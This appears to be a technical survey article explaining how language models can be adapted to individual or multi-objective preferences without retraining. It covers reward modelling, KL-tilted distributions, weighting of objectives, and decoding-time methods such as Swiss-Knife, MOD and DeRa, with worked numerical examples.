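# Personalised and multi-objective alignment of language models without retraining

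## Background: rewards, fixed models and what "training-free" means

Personalised and multi-objective alignment without retraining is a family of methods that adapt a trained language model to one person's preferences, or to a chosen balance of several aims, without changing its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Changing the weights for every user, or for every balance between, say, thoroughness and brevity, would mean training and storing a separate model each time. These methods instead act on the prompt, the probabilities of the next word, the model's internal activations, or finished answers. The model that writes the answer is called the served model. Most of the methods borrow their logic, and much of their mathematics, from the ordinary way of training a model on human preferences.

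### From logits to answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and whatever text it has produced so far, it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 (worked example). The system draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor for each token:

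π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A policy is a model viewed as a rule that gives each possible answer or next token a probability. Adding the same number to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, but adding a bonus b to a single logit multiplies that token's odds against every other token by exp(b). A program that can modify the logits can therefore steer the text without changing the model's weights.

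### Learning a reward from pairwise choices

People are better at recognising a good answer than at writing down what makes it good. Developers therefore show raters two answers to the same prompt, record which one each rater prefers, and fit a reward model to the choices. A reward model is a model, usually itself built from a language model, that gives any pair of prompt and answer a number, the reward r(x, y). The link between numbers and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

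P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it 88% (worked example). Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so comparisons cannot be used to tell whether all the answers to a prompt were good or all were poor.

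The function r(x, y) takes the prompt and the answer as inputs, but not the person who chose the answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. Their example is a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most of its customers come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money.

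Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in an idealised case, a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to pooled preferences ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of being preferred to another candidate. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof, assuming unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each answer, averaged over its opponents, equals the observed one. The predicted win rate rises with the reward, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

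Which answer training on average preferences favours depends on which answers are compared. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) considers raters of whom 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer nuanced caveats, and concludes that training on the average will favour directness. This is true if those are the only two answers. As a worked example, suppose we add a lightly caveated answer. The 60% rank direct first, light caveats second and heavy caveats last, while the 40% rank light first, heavy second and direct last. The direct answer then wins 60% of its comparisons on average, the light one 70% and the heavy one 20%, so the light answer comes first even though a majority prefers the direct one. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a tilt towards whatever is broadly acceptable, and note the old complaint that it favours bland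 options. They also report that many prominent deployments replace each split among raters with the majority's choice before fitting, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head contests they win. Under that rule, the same raters put the direct answer first.

When users are evenly split, their preference signals cancel. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which one user prefers a formal answer and another a casual one. The shared reward model scores the two answers about equally, which serves neither user.

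Pooling is still reasonable where disagreement is only noise. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that raters disagree with one another 37% of the time in one widely used set of comparisons. Researchers attribute much of that disagreement to random error, which averaging rightly removes. But the recorded choices look the same whether raters disagree through random error or because their preferences differ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral human preference. Methods that train on the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model, have the same problem.

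### The tilted distribution

A reward model by itself changes no answers. The usual next step is to look for a policy q that earns a high reward while staying close to the model one started from, here the served model π:

maximise  (average of r(x, y) over answers drawn from q)  −  β · KL(q ‖ π)

The KL divergence, KL(q ‖ π), is the average of log(q(y | x) / π(y | x)) over answers drawn from q. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as q favours answers that are unlikely under π. The number β sets how strongly departures from the served model are penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only for the kind of text it was trained on, and because a policy that maximised the score without a penalty would collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

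The problem has an exact solution, the tilted distribution:

π*(y | x) = π(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r in terms of π*, π and Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β · log Z(x) − β · KL(q ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q equals π*, so the tilted distribution is the unique maximiser.

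Suppose the served model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three answers, and a user's rewards for them are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so the products are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing these by their sum, 2.15, gives new probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. At β = 0.5 the same rewards count double and the probabilities become 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, so the third answer's probability has risen from 0.1 to about two in three.

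The tilt gives the highest net value, meaning average reward minus the penalty. At β = 1, its average reward is 1.06 and its penalty is 0.30, for a net value of about 0.77. The unchanged model has a net value of 0.50. Always giving the third answer yields a reward of 2 but a penalty of log 10, or 2.30, for a net value of −0.30.

Multiplying the reward and β by the same positive number leaves the solution unchanged, so a value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward. (Notation varies: Halpern and colleagues write β for the inverse, so a larger β in their survey gives the reward more weight.) Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β in preference training at 0.01 to 0.1 and calculated its effect when raters disagree. If 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% the other, the Bradley-Terry rewards differ by log 4. At β = 0.1, the tilt raises those four-to-one odds to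 the tenth power, about a million to one, so a model that started out indifferent between the two answers gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time after training. With a 60/40 split, it gives the majority's answer about 98% of the time (worked example).

Slocum and colleagues attribute this loss of diversity to the KL term, whereas Rafailov and colleagues say the term preserves diversity. Both can be right. Without a penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the top-scoring answer, and a large β limits this. But the same coefficient controls both how closely the policy follows the original model and how varied its answers are, and at commonly used values little of that variety remains. Slocum and colleagues use a separate coefficient for each. Their method requires training the model, and the resulting policy represents a population better but has no information about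 which member of the population is asking.

The formula matters for adaptation without retraining because it defines the ideal adapted policy using only the served model's own probabilities and a reward. Sampling from π* would give the benefit of preference training for that reward without changing any weights. Nobody can do this exactly, because Z(x) sums over every possible answer, and practical methods differ largely in how they approximate the tilt.

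### Turning the formula round

Rafailov and colleagues also read the formula backwards. Solved for the reward, it becomes

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The first part is β times the log-ratio, which is the log-probability of a text under the tuned model minus its log-probability under the untuned one. The second part depends only on the prompt. In the worked example at β = 1, the log-ratios of the three answers are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by 0.77. This constant cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. Rewards that differ only by such a constant predict the same choices between answers and lead to the same tilted distribution.

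*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) shows that any tuned model and the untuned model it came from define a reward, which is the log-ratio of the tuned model's probabilities to the untuned model's. Tilting the untuned model by this reward, with β set to 1, gives back the tuned model exactly. This holds whether the tuning used reinforcement learning, imitation of good examples or something else, as long as the untuned model gives some probability to everything the tuned one can write. Every such pair of models therefore provides a reward that needs no raters and no separate reward model. The reward is also a sum over tokens, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It can then be applied to a third model.

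The identity guarantees that the log-ratio describes the change that tuning made, but not that the change was good. Any verbal tics or unwanted caution that crept in during tuning are also part of the log-ratio. The constant is harmless within one prompt, but it causes problems when a method compares progress on several objectives, because each objective has its own constant. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) point this out in *MATO* for methods that shift weight between objectives while the model is writing the answer.

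### Whose preference, and which balance

The reward in the formula can be anyone's. Personalised alignment makes it depend on the person: Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, write it as r(x, y, u), where u is the user, and seek a separate best policy for each u. Multi-objective alignment starts from several rewards, for example one for helpfulness and one for humour, and a weight vector w, a list of numbers that fixes how much each counts. The reward in the tilt is then the weighted sum w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

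Multi-objective alignment and personalisation can each occur without the other. A company that chooses one balance of helpfulness and caution for all its customers is doing multi-objective alignment without personalisation. A user who wants explanations in the style of a particular schoolteacher has a personal preference that may not be a mixture of standard objectives.

Personalisation and multi-objective alignment become the same problem if we assume that every user's reward is a weighted sum of the same few base rewards. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) make this assumption in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They learn the base rewards from many users, then estimate a new user's weights from about ten choices between answers and apply them without changing the served model's parameters. Learning a separate reward for one person, by contrast, typically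 takes thousands of comparisons. Because of the assumption, however, the method cannot represent a taste that no mixture of the base rewards can express. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already treated the two problems as one by regarding both who made a comparison and which criterion they applied as hidden context, which an ordinary reward model averages over.

A third aim, representing a population fairly, is distinct from personalisation. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a system can predict what one user likes without representing the range of opinion in a society, and can match that range without giving a particular person a suitable answer. The 60/40 population illustrates this (worked example). A model that always gives direct answers suits 60% of users, while one that mirrors the population by giving direct answers at random 60%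 of the time suits a user on only 52% of occasions. To do better than 60%, a model needs information about who is asking.

### Three grades of "training-free"

None of these methods train the served model, but many train something else, and authors disagree about whether those are still "training-free". *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the label for alignment "without heavily retraining LLMs" and includes a method that trains a separate model to correct answers, as well as several that train reward models. Luo and colleagues count the same correction model and similar reward models as training. The methods can be sorted into three grades.

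- Nothing trained. The method uses only the served model and a description of the preference in words.
- One helper for all users. Someone trains a small additional model once, and it takes each user's preference or weight vector as an input.
- A helper for each objective or user. Every new objective, or every new person, calls for another round of training.

The grades differ mainly in how they handle a preference that nobody foresaw. With nothing trained, the user describes the preference and the method runs. A single helper works if the new preference resembles those in its training data. With a helper for each objective, a new preference requires data and a training run, but this still takes far less compute than retraining the served model for every balance of objectives. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes such methods as training once for each objective and combining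 the results to obtain the remaining trade-offs.

Skipping training saves preparation time but slows generation. In measurements by Luo and colleagues, reinforcement learning on weighted rewards took about 144 hours of training and then 0.05 seconds per token. A method that tunes one model for each objective and mixes their predictions took 131 hours of training and 0.12 seconds per token. Three methods that needed no training took between 0.10 and 0.16 seconds per token. With these three, each 300-token answer would take 30 to 48 seconds, compared with 15 for reinforcement learning (worked example).

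The grade also depends on which models have already been trained. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *ALIGNBEAM*, call their method training-free, although it mixes in the predictions of a second, safety-tuned model, because somebody else had already trained that model. Pan and colleagues concede that the served model must be capable enough to respond to such techniques, which may require earlier tuning.

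### Levels of access

A method is policy-transferable if it works on a different served model without being retrained. How far it transfers depends largely on which model internals it needs to access.

Weights are the deepest level. A method that averages the weights of several tuned models needs all of those models, and they must have the same architecture. Activations, the internal numbers a model computes while reading and writing, are the next level. A direction that corresponds to politeness in one model's activations has no meaning in another's, so someone has to find a new direction for each served model.

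Logits are easier to combine across models, because any model that uses the same vocabulary produces a list of the same length in the same order. Models from different families usually divide text into tokens differently, so for a long time logits could be mixed only within one family. Chawla and colleagues removed that restriction for their method by translating one model's logits into the other's vocabulary at each step. Providers may also withhold the logits. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026), which covers commercial machine-learning services in general, distinguishes between access to raw logits, to probabilities and to final outputs only, and notes that services often hide the logits for security. For tilting, a complete list of probabilities works just as well, because log-probabilities differ from logits only by a constant at each step.

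Text is the shallowest level and the most portable. A prompt, or a program that reads finished answers, works with any model that accepts and returns text, including closed commercial ones. Pan and colleagues rate methods that act before or after the model writes an answer as usable on closed models, and all methods that act during writing as unusable. The simplest method that acts afterwards is best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. It follows the sequence of sampling, evaluating and selecting that *Best-of-Tails* (2026) calls standard for alignment at the time of use.

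| Family of methods | What someone must train | Access to the served model | Transfers to another served model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the preference in the prompt | Nothing | Text | Yes |
| Comparing predictions with and without a preference prompt | Nothing | Logits | Yes |
| Steering activations | Nothing, or a direction for each preference | Activations | No |
| Scoring each possible next token | A reward model, once for all users or once for each objective | Logits | Usually, given a shared vocabulary |
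| Guiding with a small tuned model and its untuned version | A small model for each objective, unless one exists | Logits | Yes, given a shared vocabulary or a translation |
| Combining models tuned for single objectives | A full model for each objective | Weights or logits of every tuned model | No |
| Best-of-N | A reward model, once for all users or once for each objective | Text | Yes |
| Rewriting finished answers | A rewriting model, usually once for all users | Text | Yes |

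## What a weight on an objective means

A user who asks for answers that are "70% helpful and 30% funny" specifies a weight vector. The weights are never negative and add up to one, and an answer's combined reward is the weighted sum of its separate rewards. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes this as by far the most popular way to combine objectives. But a weight of 70% does not mean that the answers will be 70% helpful, or even that helpfulness will have 70% of the influence on them.

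### The trade-off front

One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The trade-off front is the set of available outcomes that no other available outcome dominates. Suppose the served model can give three answers, scored on helpfulness and humour. A helpful answer scores (10, 0), a funny one (0, 10) and a compromise (4, 4). None dominates another, so all three are on the front. An answer scoring (3, 4) would not be on the front, because the compromise dominates it.

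When every weight is positive, the answer with the highest weighted sum is always on the Pareto front, since any answer that dominated it would have a higher sum. If a weight is zero, the answer with the highest sum may not be on the front. For example, with all the weight on helpfulness, (10, 0) ties with (10, 3), even though (10, 3) is better.

### A compromise that no weights select

But an answer can be on the front without winning under any weights. In the worked example, if helpfulness has weight w, the helpful, funny and compromise answers total 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Either the helpful or the funny answer always totals at least 5, so the compromise never wins. A rule that maximises the lowest score would choose the compromise, because the answers' lowest scores are 0, 0 and 4. *ParetoHqD* (2025) makes the general objection that, on a front that bends inwards, only the endpoints can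 have the highest weighted sum, so users who want something in between are poorly served.

Language models sample their answers at random, so a policy can give the helpful answer half the time and the funny one half the time. That policy averages (5, 5), which beats the compromise on both objectives. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proved that when policies may randomise, the achievable average rewards form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape with no dents. Positive weights then reach every point on its front. The paper also showed that weighted sums can miss points when each policy must make one fixed choice. The objection therefore holds when choosing one answer from a list, as best-of-N does, and can hold for other restricted sets of policies.

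Whether (5, 5) is better than the coin flip depends on what the user cares about. *gTLO* (2022) distinguishes between scoring the average outcome and averaging the scores of single outcomes. The two methods agree for weighted sums but not for other rules. Under the lowest-score rule, the coin flip's average outcome scores 5, but each answer it gives scores 0. Someone who reads hundreds of answers may be happy with the coin flip, while someone who asks only once may prefer the certainty of (5, 5).

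Even with randomising, the weights cannot select a particular mixture of answers. At equal weights, the helpful answer, the funny answer and every mixture of them total 5, so the user could get any of them. At 51/49, the best policy always gives the helpful answer. The KL penalty removes these ties. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that when each objective includes the penalty, every weight vector has a single best policy, and every point on the front can be reached with some weight vector.

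Equal steps in the weights do not produce equal steps in the outcome. In a worked example with β set to 1, the served model is equally likely to give the helpful or the funny answer. A helpfulness weight of 0.5 leaves the helpful answer at 50%, but 0.6 raises it to 88% and 0.7 to 98%. Jiang and colleagues derived the speed at which the outcome moves along the front. It is the variance of the difference between the two rewards under the current policy, divided by β, up to a factor between 0.71 and 1. Outcomes therefore change quickly while the policy is split between very different answers and slowly once it strongly favours one.

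Their remedy is to choose the weights so that the outcomes are evenly spaced. They tested it by training a small model to write summaries, with rewards for quality and factual accuracy. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring outcomes was 5.9 times the smallest. Their method reduced the ratio to 2.9, although that figure varied widely between batches of test prompts.

### Why 50/50 may not be 50/50

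A weight multiplies a score, and the scale of the score comes from the reward model. Preference training does not fix a reward's offset, a constant added to every score, but the Bradley-Terry formula does set the scale by tying a gap of 1 between two scores to a 73% chance of being preferred. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates the point when it says that training fixes neither. The scale measures how consistently raters choose, not how much the difference matters to a user. As a worked example, suppose raters agree 95% of the time about which of two answers is safer and 73% of the time about which is funnier. The fitted gaps are then 2.9 and 1, so equal weights give safety nearly three times the influence, though nobody decided that it should have it.

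An objective's influence on which answer is chosen is its weight times the spread, or standard deviation, of its scores across the candidate answers. If every candidate has the same safety score, safety cannot affect the choice at any weight. With spreads of 4 and 1, equal weights of 0.5 give influences of 2 and 0.5, which is an 80/20 split.

For example, suppose answer A scores 4 above average on helpfulness and 1 below average on humour, while answer B scores 4 below on helpfulness and 1 above on humour. With helpfulness and humour each weighted at 50%, A totals +1.5 and B totals −1.5. The two answers tie only at 20% helpfulness and 80% humour, so a user who wants helpfulness and humour to count equally would have to ask for 20% helpfulness.

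The same problem arises in training. *MO-GRPO* (2025) studies a method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Rewards with a larger variance skew the result, so the paper normalises each reward separately, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, before adding them up. If the K rewards are uncorrelated, each then has a correlation of 1/√K with the combined signal, or 0.71 for two rewards. Without normalisation, two rewards with standard deviations of 4 and 1 would have correlations of 0.97 and 0.24 (worked example). *GDPO* (2026) also normalises each reward separately, but does so because normalising only the total gives many different combinations of rewards the same training signal.

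*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows that normalising scores by dividing by their spread magnifies noise when the scores are noisy and close together, and reports better results without the division in such cases. For example, if every candidate response to a request for a bread recipe is harmless, the harmlessness scores differ mostly by noise. Normalising within the batch gives that noise as much influence as real differences in helpfulness. Dividing by the spread over a large set of prompts avoids this, because an objective then has little influence when the candidates barely differ on it.

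### Swiss-Knife: normalising within a batch

Karmakar and colleagues apply normalisation while the answer is being written. At each step, a small model drafts seven candidate continuations. Three adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, score each candidate by its log-ratio per token. For each objective k, the method converts candidate i's score to

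normalised score = (rₖ(i) − mean of rₖ over the batch) / (standard deviation of rₖ over the batch)

The method adds up each candidate's normalised scores, weighted by the user's weights, and compares the candidates in pairs, counting uncertain scores less. It then samples one candidate, favouring those that won their comparisons.

Their invariance theorem is that multiplying a reward by any positive number a, or adding any number b, leaves the ranking by weighted sum unchanged. The batch mean becomes a × mean + b and the standard deviation becomes a × standard deviation. Standardising the reward therefore cancels a and b, so each objective's influence is exactly its weight.

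The theorem also implies that normalisation changes only which weights select each candidate, not whether any weights can select it, so no weights can select the (4, 4) compromise even after normalisation. Giving the objectives equal influence also does not make the output change evenly with the weight. The helpful and funny answers have equal spreads on both objectives, yet moving the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 took the helpful answer from 50% to 88%.

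In the main test, the team compared six methods on 120 prompts at seven weight vectors. Three of the vectors put all the weight on one objective, three split it between two, and one split it equally among all three. A language model judged about 840 answers per method. The overall score is the harmonic mean of three scores, so it falls sharply if any one of them is low.

| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Harmonic mean |
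|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 |
| Unsteered 7-billion-parameter model | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Best-of-N | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 |
| Averaging the weights of tuned models | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 |
| Adding a reward to next-token scores | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 |
| Mixing the predictions of tuned models | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 |

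The model with no steering was the strongest baseline, and the four baselines that used steering had worse overall scores. Mixing predictions gave the safest answers, but the model refused 67% of the prompts.

Several features of the design favour Swiss-Knife. Its candidates come from an instruction-tuned drafting model with 3 billion parameters, while the unsteered baseline is a different model. The experiment has no arm with the drafter alone, so some of the gain may come from the change of model. Swiss-Knife also used settings tuned on each objective, while the baselines used published defaults. All the models, including the judge, belong to the Qwen2.5 family from 2024. Across two runs with identical settings, the judge's harmfulness scores correlated at 0.98, but its helpfulness scores correlated at only 0.27.

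Switching normalisation off gives more direct evidence, because the drafter stays the same. On half the prompts, the average score for each answer fell from 0.741 to 0.524. Honesty fell by 0.25 and quality by 0.20, while safety hardly changed. This fits the raw scores, whose spread was much smaller for honesty (0.0008) than for harmlessness (0.0050) or helpfulness (0.0035). Karmakar and colleagues calculate that equal weights would have given honesty only 9% of the influence. However, they removed normalisation everywhere, including where it balanced the adapters' scores against the results of the pairwise comparisons. The comparisons then outweighed the adapters' scores by a factor of about 500, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of unequal spreads between objectives.

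The user's weights had little effect on the answers, even with normalisation. The correlation between the requested weight and the achieved score was 0.21 and not statistically significant. The quality score was 0.799 whether all the weight was on helpfulness or all of it was on harmlessness. The theorem guarantees a share of influence over the ranking of seven drafts, but changing the weights has little effect if the drafts are similar or one draft is best on every objective. Generation was also slow, at 2.1 tokens per second compared with 24.5 for the unsteered model.

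### Maximising the worst score

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, do without user-chosen weights. They set up a game in which one player chooses the policy π and an opponent chooses the weights:

maximise over π, minimise over w:  λ · (w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π) + …) − KL(π ‖ served model)

V₁(π) is the expected final reward on objective 1 when policy π generates the next block of text and the served model generates the rest of the answer. The setting λ corresponds to 1/β. The opponent's best strategy is to put all the weight on the objective with the lowest value, so the policy player must raise the lowest value while staying close to the served model.

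For any fixed weights, the best policy is the tilted distribution. Substituting it into the formula leaves a convex problem that a computer can solve quickly, with one unknown weight per objective. At the solution, all objectives with positive weight have the same expected value, and any objective with zero weight has an expected value at least as high. A large λ concentrates the weight on the worst objective, while a small λ spreads it more evenly.

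The practical method trains value models for the objectives but leaves the served model unchanged. It samples 16 possible blocks of 16 tokens, predicts their values, solves for the weights and keeps the block with the highest weighted sum. It then repeats these steps.

This differs from choosing the answer whose lowest score is highest. If three blocks had values of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for helpfulness and humour, the weights would settle at 50/50, and the method would keep one of the first two blocks (worked example). The game maximises the lowest *average*, and a coin flip between those two blocks gives each objective an average of 5. With short blocks, the method can correct an imbalance because the next set of weights will favour whichever objective has fallen behind, but it can't do this when each block is a whole answer.

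In tests on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024, the method averaged a reward of 1.27 on the worse of helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 1.12 for the same procedure with equal weights. It also outperformed equal weights with up to ten objectives, such as autonomy and compassion, although both did worse as objectives were added. Generating 100 tokens took 3.28 seconds, compared with 3.14 for equal weights and 0.32 for plain generation.

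The advantage was smaller when GPT-4o judged the answers. Son and colleagues counted how often the lower of an answer's two scores beat the lower score of the served model's answer. The rate was 59.1% for their method and 57.6% for equal weights. Over 1,024 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points (worked example), so the difference could be due to chance. Sampling 16 answers and keeping the most helpful one reached 58.5%. Keeping the one whose lower score was highest reached 52.6%, which Son and colleagues attribute to over-optimisation of the harmlessness reward model.

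Worst-case rules are also more sensitive to units than weighted sums are. Adding 5 to every helpfulness score turns the three answers into (15, 0), (5, 10) and (9, 4). Every weighted sum ranks them as before, but the funny answer now has the best worst score, instead of the compromise (worked example). Yet comparisons between answers cannot determine this offset. On one dataset, Son and colleagues normalised each reward using its mean and spread over the served model's own answers, so "worst" there means worst relative to the served model's usual performance.

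Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation instead, which avoids the offset problem. It measures how far each score falls short of the best achievable on that objective, multiplies the shortfall by the user's weight for that objective, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall. With equal weights it selects the compromise, with or without the added 5, and other weights can select different compromises.

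### A fixed balance or a guaranteed minimum

A fixed balance suits a user who can say how much of one quality they would give up for another and who will see many answers. Someone who reads dozens of summaries a day may accept an occasional long one in return for more detail overall. A minimum suits objectives where success on one cannot make up for failure on another. A parent choosing settings for a child's homework helper would not accept a dangerous answer because it was well explained, but a weighted sum would allow it if the explanation scored high enough. Worst-case rules are also an option when nobody knows the user's weights and there is no past behaviour to estimate them from.

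Choosing the answer with the highest minimum score does not guarantee that this score is acceptable, and it can make the choice depend on an objective that hardly matters. Suppose one answer to a tax question scores 9 for accuracy and 1.0 for humour, while another scores 3 for accuracy and 1.2 for humour. This rule picks the second answer, despite its inaccuracy, because it is slightly funnier.

A threshold is often closer to what people mean by a minimum. It selects the answer with the best weighted sum from those that are safe enough. Setting the threshold requires examples that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable, because comparisons show only which answer is safer. If the threshold applies to a policy's average safety on each prompt, it works like a safety weight that changes with the prompt. The weight is zero for the bread recipe, where the served model's answers are already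 safe, but for a dangerous request it rises until the average meets the threshold. A fixed weight large enough for the dangerous request would also apply to the recipe, where it could only make the answer less helpful.

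## Combining models tuned for single objectives

One way to avoid a new training run for every weight vector is to tune one copy of a model for each objective and combine the copies once a user supplies the weights. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed multi-objective decoding (MOD), which combines the copies' next-token probabilities.

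### From a weighted reward to a weighted product

Suppose a developer starts from one reference model, π_ref, and tunes a separate copy for each objective at the same β. If the tuning works perfectly, copy i is the tilted distribution for reward rᵢ, so rᵢ is β times the copy's log-ratio, plus a constant for each prompt. The user's reward, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, is therefore β times the weighted sum of these log-ratios, plus a constant. Putting that sum back into the tilt formula at the same β cancels β and leaves

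π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref · (π₁ / π_ref)^w₁ · (π₂ / π_ref)^w₂ · …

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling to sum to one". The reference model appears once at the front and once in each ratio, so its total exponent is 1 − (w₁ + w₂ + …). When the weights sum to one, this exponent is zero and the reference model drops out:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x)^w₁ · π₂(y | x)^w₂ · …

Generating an answer therefore needs neither the reward models nor the reference model. The result depends on all copies being tuned with the same β. If one copy was tuned at half the β of the other, its log-ratios are twice as large for the same reward, so its objective gets twice the intended weight.

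Suppose two tuned models give three possible next tokens probabilities of (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.39, 0.60). With equal weights, the product rule multiplies each token's two probabilities, takes the square root and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives about (0.14, 0.72, 0.14). A plain average gives (0.305, 0.39, 0.305). The product gives a higher probability to the token that is reasonably likely under both models, because a very low probability from either model sharply lowers a token's combined probability. The two rules can also rank different tokens first. If the models give (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.29, 0.70), the middle token has the highest product but the lowest average.

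The product rule applies to the KL penalty defined earlier. Shi and colleagues also derived rules for other penalties. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence changes the rule to a weighted harmonic mean, which would give the middle token in the first example a probability of about 91% (worked example).

Some penalty of this kind is essential. Suppose there are four possible answers, scored on two objectives. The first two score (1, −1) and (−1, 1). One of the other two scores (½, ½) and the other scores (0, 0). With equal weights, the answer scoring (½, ½) is best. But a model tuned on one objective without a penalty always gives the answer that scores 1 on that objective, regardless of which of the last two answers scores (½, ½). The tuned models therefore contain no information about which one that is, so no rule for combining them can reliably find the best answer.

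### Choosing one token at a time

Sampling whole answers from the product would require a sum over every possible answer. Shi and colleagues avoid that sum by looking for the single answer with the highest product, which stays the same because the sum only rescales the products. They proved that this answer also has the highest probability under the reference model among all answers whose weighted reward reaches a certain threshold.

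Finding the best complete answer would mean searching through all possible answers, so MOD instead chooses the best next token at each step. Every tuned model reads the prompt and the text so far. For each possible next token, the program adds up the models' log-probabilities using the user's weights, then appends the token with the highest total.

This shortcut can miss the best answer. As a worked example, suppose both models give the first token A a probability of 0.45 and B a probability of 0.55. After A, both give the same continuation a probability of 1. After B, one model gives two continuations probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the other gives them 0.01 and 0.99. At equal weights, the answer that starts with A has a weighted product of 0.45, while each answer that starts with B has one of about 0.05. MOD still starts with B, because the two models' probabilities don't differ until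 the next token.

Imperfect tuning adds further error. Shi and colleagues proved that if each copy's log-probabilities are within L of their ideal values, the product over whole answers falls short of the optimum by at most 2 · exp(C) · L, where C is an upper bound on the copies' KL divergence from the reference model. For example, with L at 0.1, the limit is 0.54 when C is 1 but almost 30 when C is 5, so the guarantee is useful only for copies that stay close to the reference model.

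### Adjusting the strength of a single objective

When the weights do not sum to one, the reference model stays in the formula. With one tuned model and a weight of λ, the product is π_ref^(1−λ) · π_tuned^λ. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, use this formula to change how strongly a model is aligned after its training has finished. Their method, DeRa, mixes the logits at each step:

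λ · (tuned model's logits) + (1 − λ) · (reference model's logits)

A λ of 0 gives the reference model and a λ of 1 gives the tuned one. Over whole answers, the formula gives exactly the probabilities that ideal training at β/λ would. In the earlier example with three answers, tilting at β = 1 gave probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Setting λ to 2 means squaring these, dividing by the original 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and rescaling so they sum to 1. The result is 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, the same as tilting at β = 0.5.

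To test the token-by-token version, Liu and colleagues tuned T5-Large, a small model from 2019, to summarise Reddit posts at β = 0.1. They compared DeRa at values of λ from 0.5 to 10 with models retrained at the matching β. Google's PaLM 2 judged summaries of 1,000 posts. DeRa and the retrained models generally performed alike, even when λ was above 1, and both did better at some values of β below 0.1 than at 0.1 itself. A developer can therefore use DeRa to find a good β and then retrain once at that value, which avoids running two models for every user.

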